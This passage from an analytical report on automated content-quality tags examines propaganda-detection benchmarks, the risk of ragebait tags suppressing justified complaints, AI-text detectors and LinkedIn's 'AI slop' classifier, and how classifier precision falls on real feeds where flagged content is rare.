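| SemEval-2020 | 536 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 | 14 | 8,981 marked passages |
| ProBel | 47,734 short texts in Arabic and English from news and social media | 23 | 64% of the Arabic texts and 28% of the English ones use at least one technique |
| Slavic corpus | 222 documents: parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish, Telegram posts in Russian | 25 | 7,412 marked passages |
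| INDI-PROPspan | 1,266 news articles about two major events in India | 20 | 3,922 marked passages |

Most of this material is news and parliamentary speeches, so good results on it may not carry over to short posts. *Hidden Persuasion* (2025) describes a contest that used text closer to such posts, manipulative Telegram posts in Ukrainian and Russian. Entrants got only the text, without the account's history or the number of reactions. They also had to mark the manipulative words, which was difficult because the manipulation was often only implied.

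People find this difficult too. In ProBel, individual annotators' markings agreed with the final version at about 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) notes that agreement in the first round of labelling for an earlier version of the SemEval data was only 0.24 to 0.28. Annotators often missed a passage but accepted it once a colleague had marked it. Some of a model's apparent false positives may therefore be correct.

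### What current models find and miss

Models score lower when they have to give a more detailed answer. The table lists the best results on four tasks. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques count for more than rare ones.

| Task | Prompted models | Models trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an English text uses any technique (Kmainasi and colleagues, macro-F1) | 0.68 (Qwen2.5-7B), 0.67 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 0.66 (GPT-5) | 0.74 |
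| Name every technique in an article (Creanga and colleagues, F1) | 0.64 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.63 (DeBERTa) |
| Name the broad strategies in a sentence (Piskorski and colleagues, micro-F1) | 0.40 in Bulgarian, 0.36 in Polish, 0.28 in Russian | Not tested |
| Mark the exact words and name the technique (Kmainasi and colleagues, micro-F1) | 0.12 in Arabic (GPT-4) | 0.42 in Arabic, 0.26 in English |

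Today's best models would probably mark the words better than GPT-4, which is old. But a small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on ProBel's labels, beat the much newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the simplest task. In Arabic, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

Jose and Greenstadt (2025) prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to look for six techniques in news articles. The scores were lower than most in the table, with a best average F1 of 0.16, compared with 0.67 for a trained system from the 2020 contest. That gap may be exaggerated. If the 0.67 comes from the contest's classification task, the trained system had a much easier job, because it only had to name the technique in passages the organisers had already identified.

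Scores also vary widely between techniques, which averages don't show. In Creanga and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.94 for loaded language and 0.64 for appeal to fear, but only 0.29 for false dilemma and 0.18 for bandwagon, which urges people to join in because everyone else has. No model scored above 0.47 for false dilemma. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because loaded language was the most common technique and an article of several hundred words has many chances to contain some. A program that always answered yes might score nearly as high.

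The five models that Piskorski and colleagues tested did best at detecting attacks on someone's reputation and manipulative wording, which includes loaded language. They all did poorly at detecting distraction, which covers changing the subject and misrepresenting an opponent. No model scored above 0.28 on distraction in any of the three languages.

This is probably because a loaded word is visible in the sentence itself, while recognising other techniques takes information from outside it. "Either we close the library or we raise council tax" is a false dilemma if the council has £2 million in unspent reserves, and a fair summary if it doesn't. A reader has to know what an opponent said to notice that someone has distorted their argument. Piskorski and colleagues report that their annotators also struggled with these techniques.

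A developer who needs to detect only a few common techniques can get much better results than the averages. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of six techniques, including loaded language and appeal to fear, and reached an average F1 of 0.82. It left out the rare techniques, some with as few as 15 examples.

### Justified anger and political speech

The most serious objection to tagging ragebait or emotional manipulation is that people are often right to be angry. Suppose a tenant writes, "Six weeks without heating, and these heartless cowards won't even answer the phone. Share this so they can't ignore us." The post expresses anger and will probably cause more, which the tenant wants because public anger may get the heating fixed. A classifier could tag the post as ragebait, and a platform that demoted ragebait would then help the landlord by showing the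 complaint to fewer people.

*Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of news videos on YouTube in South Korea and the US, finds that outrage increases engagement and warns that malicious actors could exploit this. It leaves open how platforms could reduce excessive outrage "without undermining its constructive role in holding institutions accountable".

Classifiers that detect persuasion techniques are especially likely to flag political speech. Among the sentences that Piskorski and colleagues took from parliamentary debates, 50% of the Bulgarian ones and 46% of the Polish ones contained at least one such technique, so even a perfect classifier would flag about half of them. The debates were about divisive subjects such as abortion and the war in Ukraine, and the share may be lower in routine business. Still, readers can't use a tag that applies to half of all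 sentences to identify which politicians are behaving unusually badly.

Classifiers for related categories also confuse a post's subject with its tone. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) warns that models may treat posts that merely mention violence, such as in a discussion of gun policy, like posts that attack someone. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial hate-speech tools wrongly flagged some posts that argued against hatred. Kmainasi and colleagues acknowledge that governments or companies could use propaganda detectors to suppress legitimate criticism and satire, and recommend using the detectors only to support trained reviewers.

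The Japanese study does contain a little evidence that a classifier can let some criticism through. One of its published examples of a post that isn't ragebait criticises an opposition party for punishing one of its own politicians too lightly, and another complains about an expensive cooking appliance. The model and both crowdworkers labelled these posts as not ragebait. But both are fairly calm, so they don't show how a classifier would label the tenant's post.

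### Naming the technique and quoting the words

One reply to the objection is that a tag can quote a post's wording without judging the writer's motives. The tag on the tenant's post could read "Strong emotional wording: 'heartless cowards'". The tenant would find it hard to deny writing those words, and readers can decide whether the landlord deserves them. Readers can also easily see when the tag is wrong. Before anyone sees the tag, ordinary code can check that the quoted words appear in the post.

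Tag names should describe a post without implying intent. The usual definition of loaded language includes the purpose of influencing an audience, and "propaganda technique" sounds like an accusation even when the wording is mild. "Strong emotional wording" and "presents only two options" are safer names. The same tags should also appear on posts that most people would approve of, such as an appeal for earthquake victims, or readers will take them as a sign of bad faith.

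Several tools already work roughly like this. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights sentences and names the technique used in a sentence when the user points at it. Users can also move a slider to change how confident the classifier must be. The classifier's average F1 over 23 techniques and nine languages was only 0.24 when each technique counted equally.

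*VIGIL* (2026) is a browser extension for X and news pages. It highlights biased wording, names the type of bias and explains it. The reader can then have a language model rewrite the passage in neutral terms, or hide it. The extension's automatic mode does far more than name a technique. It covers each new post until the model has finished, so the reader may see the tenant's complaint only in the model's words unless they restore the original.

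In *Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026), a small classifier scores every sentence in an article and filters out 80% to 87% of them. GPT-5.2 receives the rest, with definitions of 17 techniques, and returns a technique and an explanation. But the small classifier alone determines whether to highlight a sentence in yellow or red. If GPT-5.2 finds no technique, the highlight stays and the explanation is blank. Kimmeth and colleagues chose this design so that an uncertain answer from GPT-5.2 would never remove a warning. If a tag is supposed to come with a reason, it would be better to remove the highlight, because the objection is to marking sentences without giving one.

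Asking a model for explanations can also make it flag more. When Creanga and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it named, its recall rose from 71% to 95% but its precision fell from 54% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only three points of precision, and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly. A fluent explanation may also make a wrong tag more convincing. Afroz and colleagues cite a 2024 user study in which GPT-4's explanations encouraged critical thinking and also increased people's trust in automated systems.

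Models also scored worst at quoting the right words. The reply works only if the platform labels posts without demoting them. If it demotes every post with strong emotional wording, the tenant loses readers however politely the tag is phrased.

### A test with readers

Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested a browser extension of this kind on 506 people. GPT-4o highlighted possible propaganda in a news article and named the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of about 100:

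- One group read an article without any help.
- One read a list of 14 propaganda techniques first.
- Three used the extension, with explanations of the techniques, background information about the claims, or both.

People who used the extension scored higher on a critical thinking questionnaire than those who had no help. The group with both explanations and background information had the clearest advantage over the unaided readers, but the three extension groups did not differ significantly from one another. The extension users also read a different article from the unaided readers, which may account for some of the difference.

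The benefit didn't last. When everyone read the same article without the extension, the groups did not differ significantly, and their scores were still broadly similar a week later. People who had the extension felt more aware of propaganda but were not significantly better at judging which statements were propagandistic.

This is weak support for the design. The study measured how the tags affected readers, not whether the tags were correct or fair to the writers, and it used news articles instead of posts. It also had no group that saw only a verdict such as "propaganda", so it can't show whether naming the technique and quoting the words works better than a verdict alone. Kimmeth and colleagues plan to compare their tool with others in a user study.

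A platform could test whether quotations help readers judge tags by showing people the same posts with no tag, with the tag "ragebait", or with a named technique and a quotation from the post. Some of the tags should be wrong on purpose. If the quotations work as intended, readers will notice more of the wrong tags and think no worse of the people who wrote those posts.

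## Generic posts and AI slop

Whether a post is ragebait depends on why its author wrote it. People who call a post "AI slop" often merge two other questions, whether AI wrote it and whether it has any substance. A detector of AI text can help answer the first question, but it doesn't measure substance.

### Authorship and substance

These posts are invented.

| | Says something | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
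| A person wrote it | "We moved our bakery to a four-day week in March. Sick days halved, but we lost the Monday café trade." | "Teamwork makes the dream work. Surround yourself with winners." |
| AI wrote it | A plumber dictates notes on why a customer's boiler kept failing, and a model turns them into a clear post. | "In today's fast-paced world, leadership is about more than titles. It is about impact." |

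A platform that used an AI detector as its quality tag would demote the plumber and recommend the post about teamwork.

ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks* reports that LinkedIn uses the term "AI slop" for content that "lacks substance", however well written it seems, because the author has added no knowledge or opinions of their own. LinkedIn does not object to using AI to refine the wording. Snapchat, by contrast, bases its rule on whether AI made the whole video. In July 2026 it announced that it would stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026). That rule leaves less room for argument about taste, but it also excludes any good videos made entirely with AI.

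### How detectors of AI text work

Language models tend to choose likely words, so a detector can run a post through a model and measure how predictable each word is. Predictable text is more likely to come from AI, but some human writing, such as job advertisements and thank-you notes, is also predictable.

Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect human texts, have language models write or edit similar ones, and train the classifier to tell the two apart. Both methods estimate who wrote a post from its wording, without any record of its authorship.

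EditLens, a detector from the startup Pangram and other researchers that anyone can download, shows what such an estimate looks like. It gives each text a probability for each of four classes, from 0 (human-written) to 3 (AI-generated). Wu and colleagues, who used it in their study of LinkedIn, combined these into a score between 0 and 1:

AI score = (0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃) / 3

If the four probabilities are 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, the score is 1.7 / 3, or 0.57. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous. It can mean 50% for each of the two middle classes, so the post is probably a mixture, or 50% for fully human and 50% for fully AI, which is not a useful answer. Half of the LinkedIn posts scored between 0.41 and 0.59, close enough to 0.5 for this ambiguity to matter.

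### Why short posts and edited drafts are hard

Each word provides only a little evidence of whether AI wrote a post. Suppose a detector scores every word, and AI-written words score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than human-written ones on average. If the scores are independent and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, the detector will wrongly flag 31% of human posts that are 25 words long, 16% at 100 words and 2% at 400 words. Real detectors look at more than single words, but they are also more accurate on longer posts.

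Wu and colleagues therefore left out posts under 50 words, which removed 29% of the LinkedIn posts they had collected. This cutoff would also have excluded the invented post used earlier to illustrate genericness ("Success isn't a destination. It's a mindset..."), which has 17 words.

Edited drafts pose a different problem, because "Did AI write this?" may have no correct answer. Someone may write a post and ask a model to fix the grammar, or ask a model for a draft and rewrite half of it. The result depends heavily on how much AI help the detector's developer counts as AI writing. Pangram classed a quarter of the articles it scanned on X as fully AI-written and another 23% as AI-assisted, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Counting the assisted articles as AI nearly doubles the total.

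### How often detectors are wrong about human writing

One way to measure a detector's false positives is to run it on posts from before ChatGPT's release. Wu and colleagues ran EditLens on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from October 2012 to March 2022. It classified 6.56% of them, or about 7,200 posts, as "AI-generated" and only 41.9% as "human-written", so most of the posts got a result that suggested at least some AI involvement.

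Pangram estimates a far lower false positive rate for its detector. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the rate was roughly one in 10,000. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 11 of the old posts.

The two figures come from different products. Wu and colleagues ran a small, compressed version of EditLens, and Pangram's commercial detector may be much better. Wu and colleagues also cite independent evaluations in which Pangram and some other detectors produced few false positives, and EditLens's developers reported 90% accuracy at distinguishing human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. But results on other kinds of writing may not apply to LinkedIn, where people wrote formulaic posts long before 2022.

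A platform that is considering a detector should test it on the platform's own old posts, which takes little work because nobody has to label them. The detector may still do worse on current posts, since people who read AI text every day may have picked up some of its phrasing. The test result can also hide differences between groups of writers, including people writing in a second language.

Platforms have been using automated tools to label AI content. Shibu, in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*, calls the labels' record "spotty", with some AI work left unlabelled and some human work labelled as AI.

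### LinkedIn's classifier

LinkedIn announced its campaign against slop in May 2026. Laura Lorenzetti, a LinkedIn executive, said people were creating 14% more content than a year earlier and that AI made it easy to produce a lot of poor posts.

LinkedIn trained its own machine-learning models rather than simply adopting an AI detector. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes the training data as thousands of posts that editors and content managers labelled as generic or original, following detailed definitions. Several people usually reviewed each post. The team consists largely of former journalists and social media experts, according to Egypt Independent's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), a republished CNN report.

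This resembles what Facebook did for engagement bait in 2017, and it suits the problem better than detecting AI because the labels are based on a post's substance. But if most of the generic examples came from AI and most of the original ones didn't, the classifier might learn to recognise AI's style and still demote the plumber.

LinkedIn doesn't delete posts that the classifier flags. They remain visible to the author's direct connections, but LinkedIn limits how far it recommends them to anyone else. The company is also building classifiers for two related problems:

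- **Automated comments.** These often just summarise the post they are replying to. LinkedIn looks at their wording and at how fast and how often an account comments.
- **"Attention-bait" videos.** Entrepreneur's example is a long video of construction accidents with generic advice about workplace safety.

In October, LinkedIn's vice president of engineering, Tim Jurka, published a post on how the company detects slop and trains its AI agents (Hutchinson, *LinkedIn exec offers insight into the battle against AI slop*, 2026).

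### What "94%" leaves out

LinkedIn said that in early tests its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. The Next Web pointed out that LinkedIn had shared no data on false positives. The 94% figure doesn't show how common they are, because it could be any of three measures. The table applies each measure to an invented set of 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are generic.

| If 94% is the... | What follows | What remains unknown |
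|---|---|---|
| Recall | The classifier flags 940 of the 1,000 generic posts. | It may wrongly flag 90 original posts (a false positive rate of 1%) or 900 (10%). |
| Precision | Six in every 100 flags are wrong. | It may miss most of the generic posts. |
| Accuracy | It gets 600 of the 10,000 posts wrong. | The mistakes may be mostly missed slop or mostly wrong flags. |

The wording suggests that the figure is recall. If so, precision in this example would be 91% with the lower false positive rate and 51% with the higher one. LinkedIn would then be wrong about 9 of every 100 posts it flags and stops recommending in the first case, and 49 of every 100 in the second.

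The figure also depends on which posts LinkedIn used for the test. If it used only posts its editors agreed on, it left out the hardest cases, and the classifier will do worse on an ordinary feed.

### The button and the 40% fall

On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" and that the reports would help LinkedIn tune its models. SiliconANGLE reported that the button is one of several signals that inform LinkedIn's classifiers. LinkedIn also said it would privately tell authors when their posts sounded inauthentic.

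Rogelberg says more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, which is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users. Egypt Independent reports a million clicks, which could come from fewer people.

TechSpot's *People have clicked the "Seems like AI slop" button on LinkedIn* (2026) describes the button as a way to flag posts that members believe AI generated or that look like low-effort automated content, so a click can mean either. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that readers are bad at recognising AI text. Clicks are therefore weak evidence that AI wrote a post, though they may be better evidence that a reader found it boring.

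People could also use the button against rivals or opinions they dislike. LinkedIn says that no single piece of feedback determines a post's reach and that it has safeguards against unfair targeting. If it uses the reports to train a classifier, it should at least divide each post's report count by its views, because a popular post will get more reports than an obscure one of the same quality.

In August, Srinivasan also reported that views of posts LinkedIn classified as AI slop were 40% lower than a few weeks earlier. The demotion was probably working as designed, since LinkedIn shows the posts its classifier picks to fewer people, but the figure doesn't establish that the feed contained 40% less slop.

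Suppose generic posts got 200,000 views a day and the classifier flagged posts that accounted for half of those views. Cutting views of the flagged posts by 40%, from 100,000 to 60,000, would reduce views of all generic posts by 20%. If generic posts that the classifier missed gained those 40,000 views, the total would not fall. Wrongly flagged posts would make the result look better than it was, because views lost by good posts would count as views of slop avoided.

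Other changes may have contributed. On the day the button launched, LinkedIn announced that it was replacing its "enhance your post" tool, which used AI to edit posts, with a proofreader. Some users may also have learned to avoid wording that the classifier flags. A more convincing test would have people label random samples of viewed posts from before and after the change, without knowing which period each post came from.

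### Estimates of how much AI writes

Most published estimates of AI writing on social media come from companies that sell AI detectors. These companies use their own products to measure it and have a commercial interest in finding a lot of it.

Pangram launched a Chrome extension in April 2026 that checks posts as people scroll. Its July report covered 1,002,627 posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. The posts came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Pangram counted each post once and excluded those under 50 words. It classed 13.8% of all the posts and 25.7% of those over 250 words as AI-generated, according to a passage of the report quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*.

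This method measures what people see, so it excludes unread text on spam sites. But it only covers people who chose to install an AI detector. Spero thinks this makes the estimates too low, because these people are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. The estimates could also be too high if many of them work in technology and follow people who use AI heavily. 404 Media, which published Spero's argument, disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with it.

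GPTZero, another seller of detectors, analysed 43 million posts. The share flagged as AI-generated across social media rose from about 10% in February to just over 19% in October (Hutchinson, 2026, *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*). Some of the rise may come from adding Facebook and YouTube to the later figures, since the early figure covered only LinkedIn, X and Reddit. The share has been steady at 18% to 19% since July, when GPTZero was already measuring all five platforms.

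False positives affect some of these estimates much more than others. If a detector catches all AI posts, the true share is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

The last column of the table shows what would remain of each estimate if the detector had the 6.56% false positive rate that EditLens had on old LinkedIn posts. This is a stress test, since the commercial detectors may have much lower false positive rates.

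| Source | Posts | Flagged as AI-generated | Left after the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | LinkedIn, over 250 words | 41% | 37% |
| Pangram | LinkedIn, 50 to 250 words | 30% | 25% |
| Pangram | Reddit and Substack, longer posts | About 10% | About 4% |
| GPTZero | LinkedIn | Over 40% | Over 35% |
| Wu and colleagues | LinkedIn, at least 50 words, June 2025 to February 2026 | 23% | 18% |

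Even a fairly inaccurate detector would support the conclusion that AI writes a large share of LinkedIn posts. But more than 60% of its flags on Reddit and Substack would be wrong, so the estimate for those sites would be unreliable. If Pangram's false positive rate of one in 10,000 is right, all of its estimates are reliable.

None of these figures estimates how much slop there is. The 41% includes posts like the plumber's and leaves out every empty post that a person wrote. It also doesn't contradict LinkedIn's 40% fall, because that fall is in views of generic posts.

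### AI writing and engagement

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues published evidence that readers don't ignore AI-written posts, so a platform may not be able to leave the problem to its ranking system. Among posts by the same author, a post with an AI score 0.1 higher got 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments). That is about one more reaction for the median post, which had 66.

Most of the difference came from other features of the posts. Posts with higher AI scores were longer and had fewer links, and both features were associated with more engagement. Length accounted for 60% of the association, links for 34% and requests for engagement for 5%. With these and several other features held constant, the AI score had almost no relationship with total engagement, but still had a small one with comments.

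The study also followed 44,936 authors over time. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history and posted 10.7% more often. Authors whose score fell by that much got 6.4% less engagement per post. This doesn't prove that AI caused the gains, because someone who starts to take LinkedIn seriously might begin using AI, writing longer posts and answering more comments at the same time.

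LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, Dan Roth, told CNN that people often run a post through a model like Claude or Gemini, see it perform poorly and ask his team why. His account differs from the study's, but both could be true because people whose posts did well have no reason to ask. The study's data also end in February 2026, before LinkedIn announced that it would demote generic posts, so AI-written posts may do worse now because LinkedIn shows them to fewer people.

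The study is a good reason not to treat popularity as a sign of quality. A classifier trained to predict engagement would give high scores to long posts that ask readers to comment and contain no links. Wu and colleagues quote one popular post that promises to reveal "the only thing you need to make money on LinkedIn" to anyone who comments "TRUST". Entrepreneur reports that LinkedIn's system learns partly from how members engage with posts, so the company needs its editors' labels to correct for this bias toward popular posts.

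But the results don't show that readers enjoy slop either. They concern AI writing rather than empty writing, and people may react to a post only to be polite to a colleague.

### "It's not X, it's Y"

According to The Next Web, LinkedIn named the "it's not X, it's Y" construction as an example of the formulaic AI writing it planned to demote. Language models use it a lot, but they learned it from people. Setting one idea against another is an old rhetorical device called antithesis, and John F. Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you" is a famous example. A slogan like "Success isn't a destination. It's a mindset" could have appeared on an office poster in 1995.

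A phrase can be more common in AI writing and still be poor evidence that AI wrote a particular post. Suppose AI writes 30% of posts, and the phrase appears in 12% of those and 3% of posts written by people. Out of 10,000 posts, 360 written by AI and 210 written by people would contain it. If a classifier flagged every post with the phrase as AI-written, about 37% of its flags would be wrong.

Other supposed signs are weaker still. Wu and colleagues found that, among posts by the same author, those with an AI score 0.1 higher had only 1.6% more bulleted lines and 0.8% more emoji, although CNN's report mentions bulleted lists decorated with emoji as a sign. Posts with higher scores were less likely to end with a question, such as the much-mocked "Agree?"

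A quality tag can reasonably flag clichés no matter who writes them, but the "It's not X, it's Y" construction can also carry important information. For example, a post saying "It's not flu, it's carbon monoxide" could save a family's lives.

### Defining a generic post

A codebook for generic posts should therefore leave authorship and stock phrases out of its criteria. It could ask labellers to copy out any words that tell readers something specific, such as a result, a reason or an experience, and to mark the post as generic if they find none. A language model can follow the same instruction. The bakery post passes because it mentions the sick days and the lost Monday trade.

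The entry would need to exclude personal news such as "I'm starting at Leeds General Infirmary on Monday", which is informative to the author's connections even though it teaches them nothing about nursing. It should also exclude condolences and congratulations. Labellers will still disagree about some posts, however carefully the developer words the entry. For example, an apprentice's account of her first week may seem obvious to an electrician but useful to a school leaver.

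Invented details are a more serious weakness. A model can easily write "Last Tuesday, a client called Sarah broke down in my office", and neither a labeller nor a classifier can tell from the text whether Sarah exists. If authors learn that specific details protect their posts from demotion, they will ask their models to add them.

GPT-5.2 did poorly on Reddit's rules against low-effort comments, so the developer should test the classifier before using it. The most useful test posts have real substance, with half written without AI and half polished by a model from someone's own notes. If the classifier flags 2% of the unassisted posts and 15% of the polished ones, it is responding to AI's style, and the developer should add more polished posts with substance to the training examples or the prompt.

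## Estimating how many flags are wrong in real use

The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong on a live feed can differ from the share in testing, because the category may be more or less common on the feed and the innocent posts in the test may not resemble the ones people normally write. Developers can estimate the share roughly from test results before launch, but they can confirm the estimate only by auditing real flags.

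### From test results to precision

The formula for precision given earlier is easier to work with in symbols. If p is the prevalence of a category, r is the classifier's recall and f is its false positive rate:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all posts that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. A platform can check the calculated denominator by counting its flags, which doesn't require labelling any posts.

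On a test set that is half bait, p is 0.5 and the formula shrinks to r / (r + f). On a feed where 4% of posts are bait, there are 24 innocent posts for every bait post instead of one, so the classifier has 24 times as many chances to make a wrong flag. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

correct flags / wrong flags = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

The last factor is 1 on the balanced test and 1/24 on the feed. A classifier with 90% precision on the test makes nine correct flags for each wrong one. On the feed, it will make nine correct flags for every 24 wrong ones, a precision of 27%.

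Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven collections of safety examples and used about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, because a model that flags everything would score perfectly on harmful items alone. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) don't change with the mix of posts, unlike precision, F1 and accuracy. A developer can therefore take r and f from a balanced test and put the feed's own prevalence into the formula. But this works only if the innocent posts in the test are about as easy to classify as the ones in the feed.

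### The ragebait figures

On its balanced test, the Japanese ragebait classifier that Qi and colleagues built had a recall of 86.20% and an implied false positive rate of 18.1%. GPT-5.4 mini had classed 4.11% of a random sample of popular posts as ragebait. At that prevalence:

precision = (0.862 × 0.0411) / (0.862 × 0.0411 + 0.181 × 0.9589) = 0.035 / 0.209 = 17%

Five flags in six would be wrong, and the classifier would flag 21% of all posts. But when Qi and colleagues ran it on 17.4 million posts, it flagged only 6.42% of them, so at least one of the estimate's inputs must be wrong for that collection.

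The false positive rate is the most likely source of the problem, because the test included hard negatives. A rough detector had flagged 53% of the pool of innocent posts as probable ragebait.

If recall and prevalence carried over to the larger collection, correct flags would make up 3.5% of posts. The classifier flagged 6.42% of posts, so its precision would be about 55%. Its false positive rate would be 3.0%, compared with 18.1% on the test. The two rates are compatible, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of ordinary posts and 32% of hard negatives would average about 18% on the test's mix of the two.

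| Estimate | False positive rate | Share of posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 18.1% | 52% | 83% |
| Test rates applied at 4.11% prevalence | 18.1% | 21% | 17% |
| Actual share flagged, with the same recall and prevalence | 3.0% | 6.4% | 55% |

The last estimate is the most believable of the three, but it is fragile:

- **The samples differ.** The 4.11% comes from posts with at least 20 characters and more than 50 likes, reposts, replies or quotes. The 17.4 million also include shorter and less popular posts. If only 3% of those were ragebait, precision would be 40%.
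- **Recall may be too high.** The rough detector had also found more than 90% of the ragebait examples, so they may be easier to recognise than ragebait in general. With a recall of 60%, precision would be 38%.
- **"Correct" means that GPT-5.4 mini would agree.** People disagreed with about a quarter of the labels they checked.

Results from another collection indicate that the assumptions don't always hold. The classifier flagged only 2.45% of its 34.5 million posts, all of which had received a reply or a quote. With 4.11% prevalence and 86% recall, the correct flags alone would have covered 3.5% of posts, so prevalence or recall must have been lower there.

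Hard negatives still belong in a test, but their false positive rate should be calculated separately. A rate from an arbitrary mixture of hard and ordinary posts doesn't describe either kind, and using it in the formula gives a misleading estimate of precision.

### Three models on YouTube comments

A second case is *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), a cyberbullying benchmark that reports the full counts of right and wrong answers. Cyberbullying breaks platform rules, so it isn't a quality category, but the arithmetic is the same. Muminovic used 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos, choosing videos where more than 20% of a pilot sample of comments were abusive. In the final set, 26.3% of comments were harmful. Two people labelled the comments, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.83. The three models tested are now old.

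The last two columns of the table apply the formula to feeds with fewer harmful comments.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 4% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 2.2% | 92.0% | 58% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 3.8% | 88.7% | 48% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.5% | 9.5% | 76.7% | 28% | 9% |

Fewer than one in ten of Claude's flags were wrong on these videos, but three in four would be wrong on a feed where 1% of comments are harmful.

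The table also shows how higher recall can come with more wrong flags. In the test, Gemini caught 206 more harmful comments than Claude and wrongly flagged 271 more harmless ones, or about 1.3 extra mistakes for each extra catch. That might be acceptable for stopping bullying. But among 10,000 comments at 4% prevalence, Gemini would catch about 62 more harmful comments and wrongly flag about 700 more harmless ones, or about 11 extra mistakes for each extra catch. A platform that chose Gemini based on the test could get many more wrong flags per catch than it expected.

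These estimates may be too pessimistic, for the same reason as the 17% for ragebait. Commenters on these videos were arguing about a creator's health and honesty, and some of the harmless comments were borderline. Gemini often flagged concerned comments such as "please take care of yourself", which are presumably rarer on a baking video.

Flagging a comment only when all three models agree can raise precision. All three wrongly flagged only 12 of the same comments, a false positive rate of 0.3%. At 1% prevalence, precision could then reach at most 69%, up from 25% for Claude alone. The 69% assumes that the three together catch everything Claude catches, but they would catch less.

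### What happens on unselected posts

Hate speech researchers have measured the drop directly by labelling random posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on 240,000 random tweets from a single day. The classifiers' average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 87.2% on purpose-written test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. *NaijaHate* (2024) had already found that the usual datasets overstated performance on Nigerian tweets at least twofold.

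Part of this drop is arithmetic, since average precision falls as a category gets rarer. But the feed also contained non-hateful tweets that were easy to mistake for hateful ones. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group ("Stop spewing rubbish, fool") made up almost a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored as most hateful.

Newer models still have this problem. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, labelled a larger sample, in which 0.29% of tweets were hateful. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision, and no threshold gave the other classifiers both high recall and high precision. The scores would still help moderators a lot in deciding what to review first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%, so a moderator reviewing that group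 would find hate in roughly one tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 at random. But tagging every tweet in that group as hateful would be useless, because only about one tag in 22 would be right.

Hate speech seems to be much rarer than ragebait or generic posts, so precision for quality tags should fall less. Each platform has to measure how much less.

### Auditing the flags

To measure precision in real use, a platform takes a random sample of the posts its classifier flagged and has people label them using the codebook. The share that deserved the flag is the estimate, and its 95% margin of error is:

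margin = 1.96 × √(precision × (1 − precision) / number of posts labelled)

| Flagged posts labelled | Margin if precision is near 90% | Margin if precision is near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.2 points | ±2.0 points |

For most tags, labeling 400 flagged posts is enough to decide whether precision is acceptable. The number barely depends on the size of the platform, so a forum with 10,000 flags a month needs nearly as many labels as Facebook does.

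The sample of flagged posts has to be random. Appeals can't replace it, because people who think a flag is fair rarely appeal, and people whose reach has dropped may not know there is anything to appeal. The labellers shouldn't know which posts the classifier flagged, since that would nudge them to agree with it. Mixing in some unflagged posts and hiding the scores prevents this.

The platform must also decide whether to sample by post or by view. If every flagged post has the same chance of selection, the result is the share of flags that are wrong. If posts with more views have a higher chance, the result is closer to how often the tags readers see are wrong. A tag that errs mostly on popular posts can have a low error rate by post and a high one by view.

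### How Meta measures precision

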